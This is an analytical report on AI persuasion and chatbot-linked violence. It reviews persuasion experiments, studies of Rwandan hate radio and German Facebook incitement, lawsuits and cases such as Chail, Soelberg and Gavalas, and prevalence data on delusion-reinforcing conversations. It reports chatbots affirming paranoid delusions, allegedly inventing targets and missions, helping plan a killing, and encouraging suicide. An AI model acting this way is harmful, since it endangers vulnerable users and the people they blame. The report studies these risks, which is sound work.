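The assistant also always argued against what its users believed, whereas sycophantic models mostly agree with them. A model that agrees with its users needs no clever opening, and its replies are less likely to feel like persuasion. In a further check, the researchers scored replies with a reward model, which rated the discreet replies well above overtly persuasive answers to the same messages. Training a chatbot on user approval would therefore tend to make it lecture people less, but could still make it encourage what they already think. The experiment did not measure the effects of that encouragement.

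The study measured attitudes but not actions. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on signatures, so a tiny effect on opinion does not rule out a larger one on behaviour. But their participants had a full conversation about the petition, and a passing remark would probably get far fewer people to sign.

The average could also hide large differences between people. One person in eighty moving from one end of the five-point scale to the other would produce the same average, even if nobody else moved. The researchers compared 17 subgroups and found few clear differences. People who trusted the platform before the experiment moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for people who did not, but chance could explain the gap. A group of 1,422 is also far too small to reveal very rare reactions.

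Other features of the study, such as paying participants to talk with the chatbot often and adding economics prompts, probably made its estimate too high for ordinary use. Others probably made it too low. Participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive material, and they had used this chatbot for only a month. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions, although further training can make a model more persuasive.

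### The missing evidence from elections

The experiment appeared during a debate over whether laboratory results are much of a guide to the real world. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that they are not. He reasons that if AI out-persuades experts, campaigns and intelligence agencies should be using it with visible success. By his account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated their opponents by about four points.

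This is a weak test of AI persuasion, because the most striking laboratory results depend on conversation, and nobody converses with an advertisement. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. Tadepalli's example of canvassing by text message is more relevant. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Persuasion may not take an hour, since conversations in the largest laboratory study averaged nine minutes, but even a very persuasive chatbot will achieve little if 98% of people never reply.

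Covert campaigns that humans run with AI have also struggled to find an audience. According to Tadepalli, none of the five in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) explains this by calling persuasiveness "the 'easy' part" and saying that it is harder to get someone's attention or change a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. An AI-written argument costs very little to produce, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes on reaching someone who will read it.

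A popular chatbot avoids part of this problem because people choose to open it every day, but few of their conversations are about any given political issue. In the eight-week experiment, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and economic problems in 1.8%. According to Anthropic, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, were about elections and voting. Still, 0.5% of a billion conversations is five million, and the people in them chose the subject themselves.

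### Could the effects be there but hidden?

Tadepalli looks for evidence in election results and on social media, where influence on many people would eventually become visible. Private influence on scattered individuals would not show up in either unless they posted about it, and the spiral personas came to light only because users did. The lack of public evidence is therefore strong evidence against a large change in voting, but much weaker evidence against a few thousand people coming to believe something dangerous. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* does not depend on public evidence, because its researchers had the transcripts and a control group. It is better evidence about the typical user's political opinions than election results or laboratory studies.

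In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) considers both kinds of evidence and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. Linch's best guess is that AI is better than a typical person but worse than a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes relationships and mass movements. Linch also describes a case where a model seems to have done better outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated the model's written arguments, had put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile.

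The accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic for that reason, since a harmful persuader would not follow research ethics either. But the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts easily got their attention. This fits Simon's explanation well and suggests that a model can be very persuasive in everyday life wherever people already want to discuss the subject.

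Another reply to the sceptics is that nobody has seriously tried to train a widely used chatbot to change its users' opinions. There is no public evidence that a company has done so. The training would require many real people to practise on, or a convincing substitute for them, but a company with a popular chatbot already has the people. Such training might not achieve much while exposure remains the main limit, because the models in the eight-week experiment were already persuasive once a conversation began. It would matter more if the model also learned to bring up a subject or keep someone talking about it.

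Even the claim that today's models are highly persuasive depends on the test. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran fifteen models through nine published tests, most of which have the model try to persuade another language model instead of a person. Seven models came first on at least one test. The average agreement between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, and it was zero among the five most advanced models.

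Some of the disagreement arose because models refused some tasks and not others. Leaving out the refused attempts raised the average agreement to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two on four of the five tests of honest argument and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, partly because it refused to take part. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when told to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the other model in 91% of attempts, compared with a median of 63% across all the models. A model with a low score could therefore still manipulate very effectively if a bad update or an altered system prompt removed its reluctance. Dementaviciute and colleagues add that being able to persuade people, or willing to do so when told, is different from tending to do so unasked, which none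 of the nine tests measures.

Exposure may rise from its low level in 2026. One argument in the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is that future systems could shape nearly everything a person and their friends and allies read, making AI impossible to avoid. The eight-week experiment tested one assistant making an occasional remark to people who got the rest of their information elsewhere. A person who relied on one model for news, advice and company would have far fewer chances to hear a different account.

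## How often have mass broadcasts moved people to violence?

Experiments on mass incitement would be unethical, so the closest evidence comes from history. Rwanda is one of the few cases that researchers have tried to measure. In 1994, radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, and one popular station called for the extermination of the country's Tutsi minority. By the best-known estimate, the station was responsible for about a tenth of participation in the genocide. Critics dispute that figure, and it comes from a country where the government wanted the killing and militias recruited in person. Studies of Germany under the Nazis and in the 2010s suggest that hostile messages work mainly where people are already receptive.

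### The persuasion rate

If a message raises some behaviour by one percentage point, it may have barely worked, or it may have worked very well on the few people it could have changed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, therefore compare studies by the persuasion rate. This is the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive a message and were not already going to do what it asks. Researchers compare a treatment group T, which a campaign targets, with a control group C:

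f = 100 × (yT − yC) / ((eT − eC) × (1 − y0))

Here y is the share of a group that takes a given action, e is the share that receives the message, and y0 is the share that would have taken the action without any message.

Suppose a campaign posts reminders to vote, and turnout in the targeted group is 1 point higher than in the control group. In the targeted group, 10% received a reminder, and 80% would have voted anyway. Out of every 1,000 people targeted, 100 received a reminder, and 20 of those would not otherwise have voted. Ten extra people voted, so the reminder persuaded 10 of the 20 people it could have persuaded, a rate of 50%.

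Real persuasion rates are usually lower. In a 1998 election in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing had a persuasion rate of 15.6% for getting people to vote, while mailed cards had a rate of 1%. These figures may be too high, since *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true causal rate.

The compliance rate is the share of people exposed to a message who carry out the act it urges and would not have done so otherwise. The persuasion rate is the same measure, except that it leaves people who would have acted anyway out of the exposed group. For violence, the two rates are nearly the same, because almost nobody would have attacked the target without the message. To calculate either rate, researchers need to know who heard the message and how much violence there would have been without it.

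### Radio in Rwanda

Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of about 10%. A Tutsi-led rebel army had been fighting the Hutu-dominated government since 1990. In April 1994 someone shot down the president's plane, and extremists took over the government. By late July, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsi.

Hutu hardliners had launched the station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the year before. It attracted listeners with popular music, gossip and call-in shows, and its presenters called Tutsi people "cockroaches". During the genocide they named individuals as enemies and sometimes told listeners where to find them. They also made clear that the government would not punish killers and that Hutu who refused to join in counted as accomplices of the enemy. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders of instigating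 genocide.

RTLM's founders probably placed its transmitters where they expected a sympathetic audience, so simply comparing areas that could hear the station with areas that could not would be misleading. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) avoids this problem by using differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. Yanagizawa-Drott used software that models how radio waves travel over terrain to predict reception from the two transmitters in every 90-metre square of the country. He then compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative area, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception were mostly luck, because they depended on whether a hill happened to block the signal.

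He measured participation by the number of people local courts prosecuted for violence during the genocide. About 77,000 cases involved organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 involved violence by individuals outside any armed group. Across 1,065 villages, full reception was associated with 62% to 69% more prosecutions than no reception. The government's own station, Radio Rwanda, was much less extreme, and its reception had no detectable effect, so access to radio alone does not explain the result.

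Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM caused about 51,000 people nationwide to take part, or 10% of all participants. It accounted for 29% of participation in militia violence and 6.5% in individual violence. Of the roughly 22,000 people it added to militia violence, about 16,000 took part because of reception in other villages within 10 kilometres, not in their own. He found no such spillover for individual violence. The militia spillover probably arose because the broadcasts won over some militia members, who then went to neighbouring villages and recruited or pressured others. Its size is uncertain, and the data are compatible with a spillover only a quarter as large.

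### How much did the radio matter?

The political scientist Scott Straus thinks most commentators have greatly exaggerated the role of the Rwandan radio station RTLM. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, draws on his 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, sampled at random in 15 prisons. None named radio as the most important reason they took part. When he asked directly whether the radio had led them to join attacks, about 15% said yes. Most had joined after someone asked them in person, usually an official, a prominent local or a group of violent men.

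Straus also objects that most of the killing had happened by mid-May, before the most inflammatory broadcasts on record. This is weaker evidence than the survey, because only four of the 34 surviving transcripts definitely come from the first month. He accepts that broadcasts naming targets led to attacks in and around the capital, Kigali. The tribunal listed about ten examples, and he points out that even 200 would be a tiny fraction of the violence.

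These are good reasons not to treat radio as the main cause of the genocide, but Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate does not imply that it was, because it leaves 90% of participation to other causes. The two accounts also agree more than they seem to. Perpetrators who said that radio had incited them were more likely to have led the killing, although they may have been the most extreme to begin with. A few such listeners could have recruited many men who would truthfully tell interviewers that a neighbour had persuaded them. When Straus republished his research as *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), he still called the radio's effects marginal and conditional, which is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate.

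Accounts of the transmitters are harder to reconcile. Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from the government's broadcasting agency, reports a 1,000-watt main transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt transmitter in Kigali. Straus cites a radio technician who testified that the mountain transmitter was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, the reception map is wrong for many villages.

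Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception in a village is a poor measure of who listened. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, at work and in other people's houses, and many farmed on slopes where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, but Yanagizawa-Drott's map shows reception for only about 20% of the population.

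Danning also tested whether a village's radio reception helps predict its violence. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict the rest, with and without the reception data. Each version was right about 64% of the time when picking which of two random villages had more participation.

Neither argument disproves the estimate. If reception is an imprecise measure of listening, the error will usually hide part of a real effect. It would create a false effect only if it was related to something else that drove the violence. Danning suggests this could have happened because the terrain may have influenced both where people settled and how accurately the software predicted their reception. A modest cause could also easily fail his prediction test, because villages differed in so many other ways. Danning thinks the broadcasts probably contributed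 to particular killings. He worked for an American organisation that campaigns for free speech, but he has published his data, so anyone can rerun his test. A tenth is still a reasonable estimate, but the evidence is thin, particularly for individual violence, where the effect is only weakly significant.

Rwanda had 1,513 villages with an average of about 4,850 people, and 20% of that population, or nearly 1.5 million people, lived within range of RTLM. If the estimate of the station's effect is roughly right, its broadcasts added about 35,000 participants excluding spillovers, a little over 2% of the people in range. The rate among Hutu adults who listened must have been higher, because the 1.5 million includes children, Tutsi and people who never heard a broadcast.

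### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Some Germans attacked them, although the country was at peace and its government opposed the violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. They counted how many posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) contained the word "refugee" each week, and estimated what share of each municipality's residents were active on that page.

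Incidents rose most in places with many Facebook users during weeks with many posts, as expected if Facebook contributed to the violence. The increase from a quiet week to a busy one was larger in municipalities with many users than in those with few, by about 35% of the average incident rate. Neither the AfD's vote share nor posts about Muslims or the European Union predicted this pattern. The researchers got similar results when they measured general Facebook use by counting local users of the Nutella page.

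People in those places might still have been more hostile to refugees for reasons unrelated to Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at times when people could not get onto the site. The link between posts and attacks disappeared during eight large Facebook outages and in 313 cases where a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week.

The local outages are weaker evidence than they appear. There were 3,335 incidents in nearly 500,000 municipality-weeks, so the average rate implies only about two incidents in the 313 municipality-weeks with outages. A result based on so few events could easily be a coincidence, although the researchers' statistical test suggested that it was not. The Facebook failures are more informative because they affected the whole country, which had about 30 incidents a week, but there were only eight of them.

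Müller and Schwarz describe Facebook as spreading hostility that had other sources, such as local xenophobia. Serious violence was rare. Two thirds of the incidents were damage to property, and there were 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks in just over two years. More than 300,000 people followed the AfD's Facebook page. Even if a different follower had carried out each assault and arson attack, 99.7% of the followers would have committed neither crime.

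### What listeners already believed

The same broadcast can have opposite effects on different audiences. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with different exposure to radio, which they estimated partly from signal strength. Unlike Yanagizawa-Drott, they could check their estimates against local radio subscriptions. After the Nazis had established their rule, radio propaganda led ordinary citizens to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. It was most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been high. Where anti-Semitism had been low, the broadcasts reduced these acts and denunciations.

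In Rwanda, RTLM's effect was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. A national average can therefore hide the fact that a message strongly affected one group and repelled another.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

RTLM named targets and called for killing. More often, a public figure vilifies a person or group for months without asking anyone to do anything, and eventually a stranger attacks. Some commentators call this stochastic, or random, terrorism. They argue that public vilification makes an attack more likely, although nobody can predict who will carry it out or when. Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn down next year, but not which ones.

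Critics object that nobody can test the theory on a single case. An investigator may be able to show that an attacker had heard the speeches, but not that he would have stayed at home without them. If no attack follows, a supporter of the theory can still say that the risk rose. For example, nobody is known to have attacked Will Stancil after Grok's violent posts about him, but we can't tell from that whether the posts put him in danger. A label that fits either outcome is also easy to use against anyone who harshly criticises a public figure.

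The theory can be tested by comparing many places, and the studies of Rwanda and Germany tested something close to it. If a group of towns has 100 attacks without a message and a similar group has 130 with it, the message probably caused about 30 of them, though nobody could say which ones. That difference would not be enough to convict the speaker over any one attack, but it would be enough to conclude that the message was dangerous. The same reasoning applies to a faulty chatbot, even though "terrorism" implies a purpose the chatbot may not have.

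### From radio to chatbots

Much of what made RTLM effective would be missing if a chatbot urged people to attack the pensions director. RTLM's listeners were living through a civil war, and militias were ready to organise them. They had good reason to think that refusing was dangerous, that they could loot their victims' property, and that killing would go unpunished. A chatbot user who attacked an official would expect to go to prison.

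Listeners also knew that their neighbours had heard the same broadcast. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, militia participation hardly increased with reception until a large part of the village was covered, then rose sharply. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern is consistent with people being readier to join when they thought others would. Chatbot conversations are private, so someone persuaded by a chatbot would not know who else was willing and would probably have to act alone. For all these reasons, the 2% from Rwanda is far too high to use as an estimate for AI models.

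In other respects, a chatbot has the advantage over radio. Most of the perpetrators in Straus's survey joined because somebody talked to them, and a chatbot can do that too. Unlike a radio station, it can answer a user's doubts and return to the subject with him the next day, though it can't threaten him or go with him as a recruiter could. It can also tailor its message to each person. Nazi radio reached everyone in range, including people it repelled. A chatbot could encourage a grievance only in users who welcomed it, much as the model in the simulations by Williams and colleagues did with harmful behaviour, and would then provoke much less opposition.

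The German refugee case is probably the closer precedent, since the attackers had no state behind them and social media mostly spread a hostility that already existed. If chatbots also mostly spread existing hostility, the people most likely to act are those who already have a grievance, and they are also the most likely to bring it up with a chatbot.

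## What happens when a vulnerable user brings a grievance to a chatbot?

The furious man in the pensions story already thinks the director is a thief when he opens the chatbot. Suppose he has also lost his job, sleeps badly and lives alone. He types that his payment stopped the week after he complained to the office, and asks whether that could be a coincidence. A good reply would explain that payments stop for many reasons and how to find out which one applies. A sycophantic reply would agree that he is right to be suspicious and suggest a motive by adding that officials often punish people who complain.

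The next evening he tells the chatbot about a misdated letter and a van that has parked outside twice. The chatbot's input now includes the previous night's conversation, or a stored summary of it, so a reply that works the van into the story fits that input better than one that suddenly doubts the whole story. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) describe a similar pattern in tests for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. Once a chatbot had adopted a way of responding, it often kept to it for the rest of the conversation.

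A few weeks later his sister tells him that the van belongs to a plumber. He asks the chatbot whether she might be working with the office. If it says that she might, he loses the person best placed to correct him. A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 feared a former boyfriend whose account the company had suspended the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. A *Complaint* (2026) filed in San Francisco the day she sued, evidently hers, describes a similar exchange. It alleges that when people close to the man asked him to see a mental health professional, he asked GPT-4o for its opinion, and the model told him he was a "level 10 in sanity".

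Dukić and colleagues call such exchanges closed-loop conversations because they are private and nobody else interrupts or disagrees. A chatbot will discuss the van at any hour for as long as he likes, whereas a friend who heard about it every night for a month would get bored or start to worry.

The same pattern appears in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations. Anthropic's summary of the study describes users who presented speculative or unfalsifiable theories and got replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". Some then built increasingly elaborate stories. Because users usually asked for these judgements and rarely pushed back, Anthropic concludes that making models less sycophantic is necessary but would not be enough.

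### Reinforcing a belief or planting a new one

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making someone more extreme: reinforcing a belief they already care about, and promoting one they don't care about. No humans took part. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played 3,309 characters based on real respondents to an American social survey, and a second copy acted as the influencer.

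The influencer first found out what each character cared about. Most of the beliefs were mundane. A character might care a lot about the benefits of spending time outdoors, and not at all about whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The influencer then spent a 30-turn conversation trying to radicalise the character about one of these two beliefs. In control runs, it discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character six questions about how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war for the belief.

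Both approaches made the characters more extreme than neutral discussion did. To compare them, the researchers subtracted the score in the matching control runs from each approach's score. Reinforcing an existing belief had the larger effect on all six measures, and the gap widened as the conversation continued. Promoting an unimportant belief raised support for violent protest only slightly, and only after about ten turns. Of the eight reinforcement tactics tested, criticising the belief's opponents produced the greatest acceptance of violence, although no tactic had the largest effect on every measure.

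The effect also spread to related beliefs. A character that had grown more enthusiastic about the outdoors would come to value fresh air and hard work more, while its view of the unimportant belief changed much less. If people respond in the same way, encouraging a man's anger at the pensions director could make him more suspicious of the director's staff.

The result may not hold for people, because the study used language models playing characters. Seckin and colleagues write that their study is about the weaknesses of AI agents and is not meant to shed light on humans. Sycophancy may account for part of the change in the characters. The researchers take the spread to related beliefs as evidence against that explanation, but a model could also have learned from its training text which opinions usually go together. The result is worth taking seriously mainly because it agrees with evidence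 from humans. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, and Nazi radio had the most effect where anti-Semitism was already strong.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and the Queen

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act, and received a nine-year sentence. His is the only one of the five cases described here that a criminal court has decided.

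The timeline in Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, shows that Chail had chosen his target and obtained his weapon before he began talking to the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. He bought the crossbow on 9 November. On 2 December he joined Replika, an app on which people create AI companions, and started talking to one he named Sarai.

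The chatbot then encouraged him. Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) report that the two exchanged more than 5,000 messages before his arrest, over 200 a day. On 5 December, Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked eight days later whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it told him that this would be all right.

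But the chatbot also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, realised that he was not a killer, and gave himself up. As a defendant, he had an obvious interest in saying so, but the chatbot may have made him both more willing to go to Windsor and less willing to shoot when he got there.

Chail was seriously ill, though the psychiatrists disagreed about parts of the diagnosis. He said he had interacted with "angels" since primary school, and believed that Sarai was one of them. He heard voices in radio static. He wrote in his journal that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle. But he also heard a voice that he took to be Sarai's, so nobody can tell from the journal whether the remark came from the app. Dr Brown, the psychiatrist in charge of his care, thought that the chatbot had apparently encouraged him and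 that he was particularly vulnerable to it because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. LBC's *Queen assassin case exposes ‘fundamental flaws’ in AI* reports that Hilliard referred to this evidence when sentencing him.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the Connecticut house they shared. Police established these facts, but most of what is known about ChatGPT's role comes from videos he posted and from lawsuits.

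The videos show several hours of his conversations. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and wrote that he had a divine purpose. It also affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was spying on him and that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him. The public chats do not specifically discuss killing his mother or himself.

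Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT described nearly everyone around Soelberg as an enemy, from his friends to delivery drivers, and never suggested that he speak to a mental health professional. The estate also says OpenAI has declined to provide the complete chats. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, did not address the merits, and said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

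It is unclear whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first cast suspicion on his mother, Adams. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, says that ChatGPT began by confirming suspicions he already had. The firm's complaint, quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, also alleges that the chatbot convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. These allegations could describe two stages of the same process. The model supplied the target if he arrived believing that somebody was watching him and it suggested his mother, but it amplified his accusation if he named her first. The complete chats could settle this, but the videos show only what he chose to publish.

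In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed a suit by Soelberg's estate over his suicide to continue alongside a state suit by his mother's estate over her killing (Daily Journal, 2026). He did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame for either death.

Adams had never used ChatGPT and, according to her estate, did not know that it was telling her son she was a threat, so she could not contradict it, warn anyone or move out. If a chatbot told thousands of strangers that a pensions director was a threat, the director would be just as unaware and unable to respond.

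### Alexander Taylor and OpenAI's executives

In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old Florida man with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Taylor fell in love with a character called Juliet that he talked to through ChatGPT. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed her and spoke of taking revenge on the company's executives, but he never reached them. In April 2025, after his father had called the police, Taylor charged at officers with a knife and they shot him dead.

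Taylor's delusion led him to target OpenAI, since only the company could have removed Juliet. It is unclear whether he or the chatbot first blamed OpenAI. Without a chatbot he would have had no Juliet to avenge, so in this case the product was part of the grievance as well as a possible source of encouragement. But no court has examined the conversations, and Taylor had been ill long before this.

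### Jonathan Gavalas and the airport

The allegations about Jonathan Gavalas are the most serious because the model allegedly provided both the grievance and the plan. Gavalas, a 36-year-old who worked for his father's business in Florida, had been using Google's Gemini to plan travel and to write. According to a New Republic commentary based on his family's lawsuit, his use changed after he switched to Gemini's voice mode. Gemini allegedly told him that it was sentient and loved him, and convinced him that federal agents were watching him to suppress evidence of AI consciousness.

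On 29 September 2025, according to the lawsuit, Gemini sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses, saying that the truck was carrying a humanoid robot. He went, but no truck came. The chatbot then allegedly encouraged him to kill himself, and he died soon afterwards. Google replied that the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and that it works to keep users grounded in reality, but that its models are "not perfect".

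Google's reply is relevant to who started the story. If Gavalas asked for a thriller and Gemini wrote one, he requested fiction but not a real-world mission. If Gemini introduced the agents and the truck while he was asking about something else, this would be much closer to incitement that no human had requested. In either case, his trip to the airport suggests that he had stopped treating the story as a game. When a model continues a story without checking whether the user still knows it is fiction, the user may take the story's instructions as real orders.

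### The Gates case

In November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife draw up a plan to kill him as their marriage was failing. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. No court has found that she tried to harm him. Her lawyer had not responded to a request for comment when Daily Pioneer published *US man sues OpenAI*.

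The suit says she had used ChatGPT for work and household questions before consulting it about her marriage. It then allegedly became an "echo chamber and amplifier" for her belief that her husband was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that, according to the suit, the chatbot later wrote a "personalized plan". When she framed a dangerous question as self-protection, it allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police.

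If the allegations are true, the user supplied the target and the model supplied at least part of the plan. The alleged reply about her reasons would also show how agreeing with a user can weaken a safeguard. A model that takes a frightened user's account of her husband as fact will treat her as the potential victim, and a question it should refuse can then look like a request for help.

| Case | Who chose the target | Who made the plan | Evidence |
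|---|---|---|---|
| Chail, 2021 | Chail, before using the chatbot | Chail; the chatbot reassured him about timing | Guilty plea, messages and the judge's account |
| Taylor, 2025 | Unclear who first blamed OpenAI | Taylor, as far as is known | Press reports |
| Soelberg, 2025 | Unclear; he arrived with suspicions, according to his estate | No plan appears in the public chats | Police account, his videos and untested lawsuits |
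| Gavalas, 2025 | Gemini, according to the lawsuit | Gemini, according to the lawsuit | Untested lawsuit; Google describes a role-play |
| Gates, 2025 | His wife, according to the lawsuit | ChatGPT helped, according to the lawsuit | Untested lawsuit; prosecutors dropped the charges |

These cases differ from ordinary misuse, in which an attacker consults a chatbot while preparing something he has already decided to do. The New Republic cites a research network's count of at least five cases of such misuse worldwide. Chail had also already made up his mind, but his case differs because he used Sarai more for reassurance and affection than for help with the attack.

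### How often it happens

Lawsuits and trials cannot show how common the loop is, because almost none of these conversations lead to court. The best published rates come from the study of Claude, which covered one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might undermine a person's judgement.

| Type | What it means | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user's beliefs become less accurate | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
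| Value judgement distortion | The user's judgements move away from values they really hold | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | About 1 in 6,000 |

"Severe" means that the model's role was so extensive that it fundamentally compromised the user's own judgement. Severe reality distortion included confirming delusions or making up information. In severe action distortion, the model usually wrote a complete script or step-by-step plan for a personal decision, such as a message to a former partner. Mild forms of all three were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

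The researchers measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs or actions, but they could not check what happened to the person. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations, and the researchers validated its ratings against human labels. Anthropic was also studying its own product. The rates cover much more than grievances. For example, confirming without caveats that a user has a rare disease counts as severe reality distortion, even with no grievance involved. The rate for false accusations against a person must therefore be lower than 1 in 1,300, but Anthropic's summary does not include it.

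In a smaller set of conversations, users appeared to have acted on false beliefs. Anthropic describes about 50 instances in which people came to believe conspiracy theories or other false stories and then, for example, sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most kept believing the story. The consequences Anthropic lists include legal trouble and isolation, but not violence. This is only weak evidence that none of these users were violent, because someone who had attacked a neighbour might not mention it to Claude.

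Four factors made distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. The potential for distortion increased with the severity of each. Vulnerability was the most common factor, and about 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Rates of potential distortion were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which would usually include complaints about a husband or a mother.

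The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot say why. Sycophancy was falling over the same period, so people may have become more willing to discuss sensitive matters with a chatbot. The kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in September 2026 would be about 840,000. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how they are measured can change the estimate considerably.

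OpenAI's figure of about 1 in 1,400 is close to Anthropic's 1 in 1,300 only by coincidence. OpenAI counted people who seemed ill, however well ChatGPT answered them, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, whether or not the user was ill. Neither figure shows how many people are in a paranoid state, name a specific enemy and get agreement from the model, which would be the number most relevant to violence.

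### Testing chatbots with scripted users

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies without putting anyone at risk if they write the user's messages themselves. Dukić and colleagues did this with ten chatbots and companions in a study published in July 2026. Their scripts covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and took the user through three phases: first contact with an extremist idea, reinforcement of it, and movement towards harmful action. The researchers rated about 1,800 replies for risk on a scale from one to five.

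Arya, a chatbot from the fringe company Gab, produced most of the high-risk replies, giving 162 in 180 attempts. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a model's design mattered more than what the user wrote. Arya is weak evidence about unintended behavior, because its developer could have configured it to tolerate extremism, in which case a human approved how it responds.

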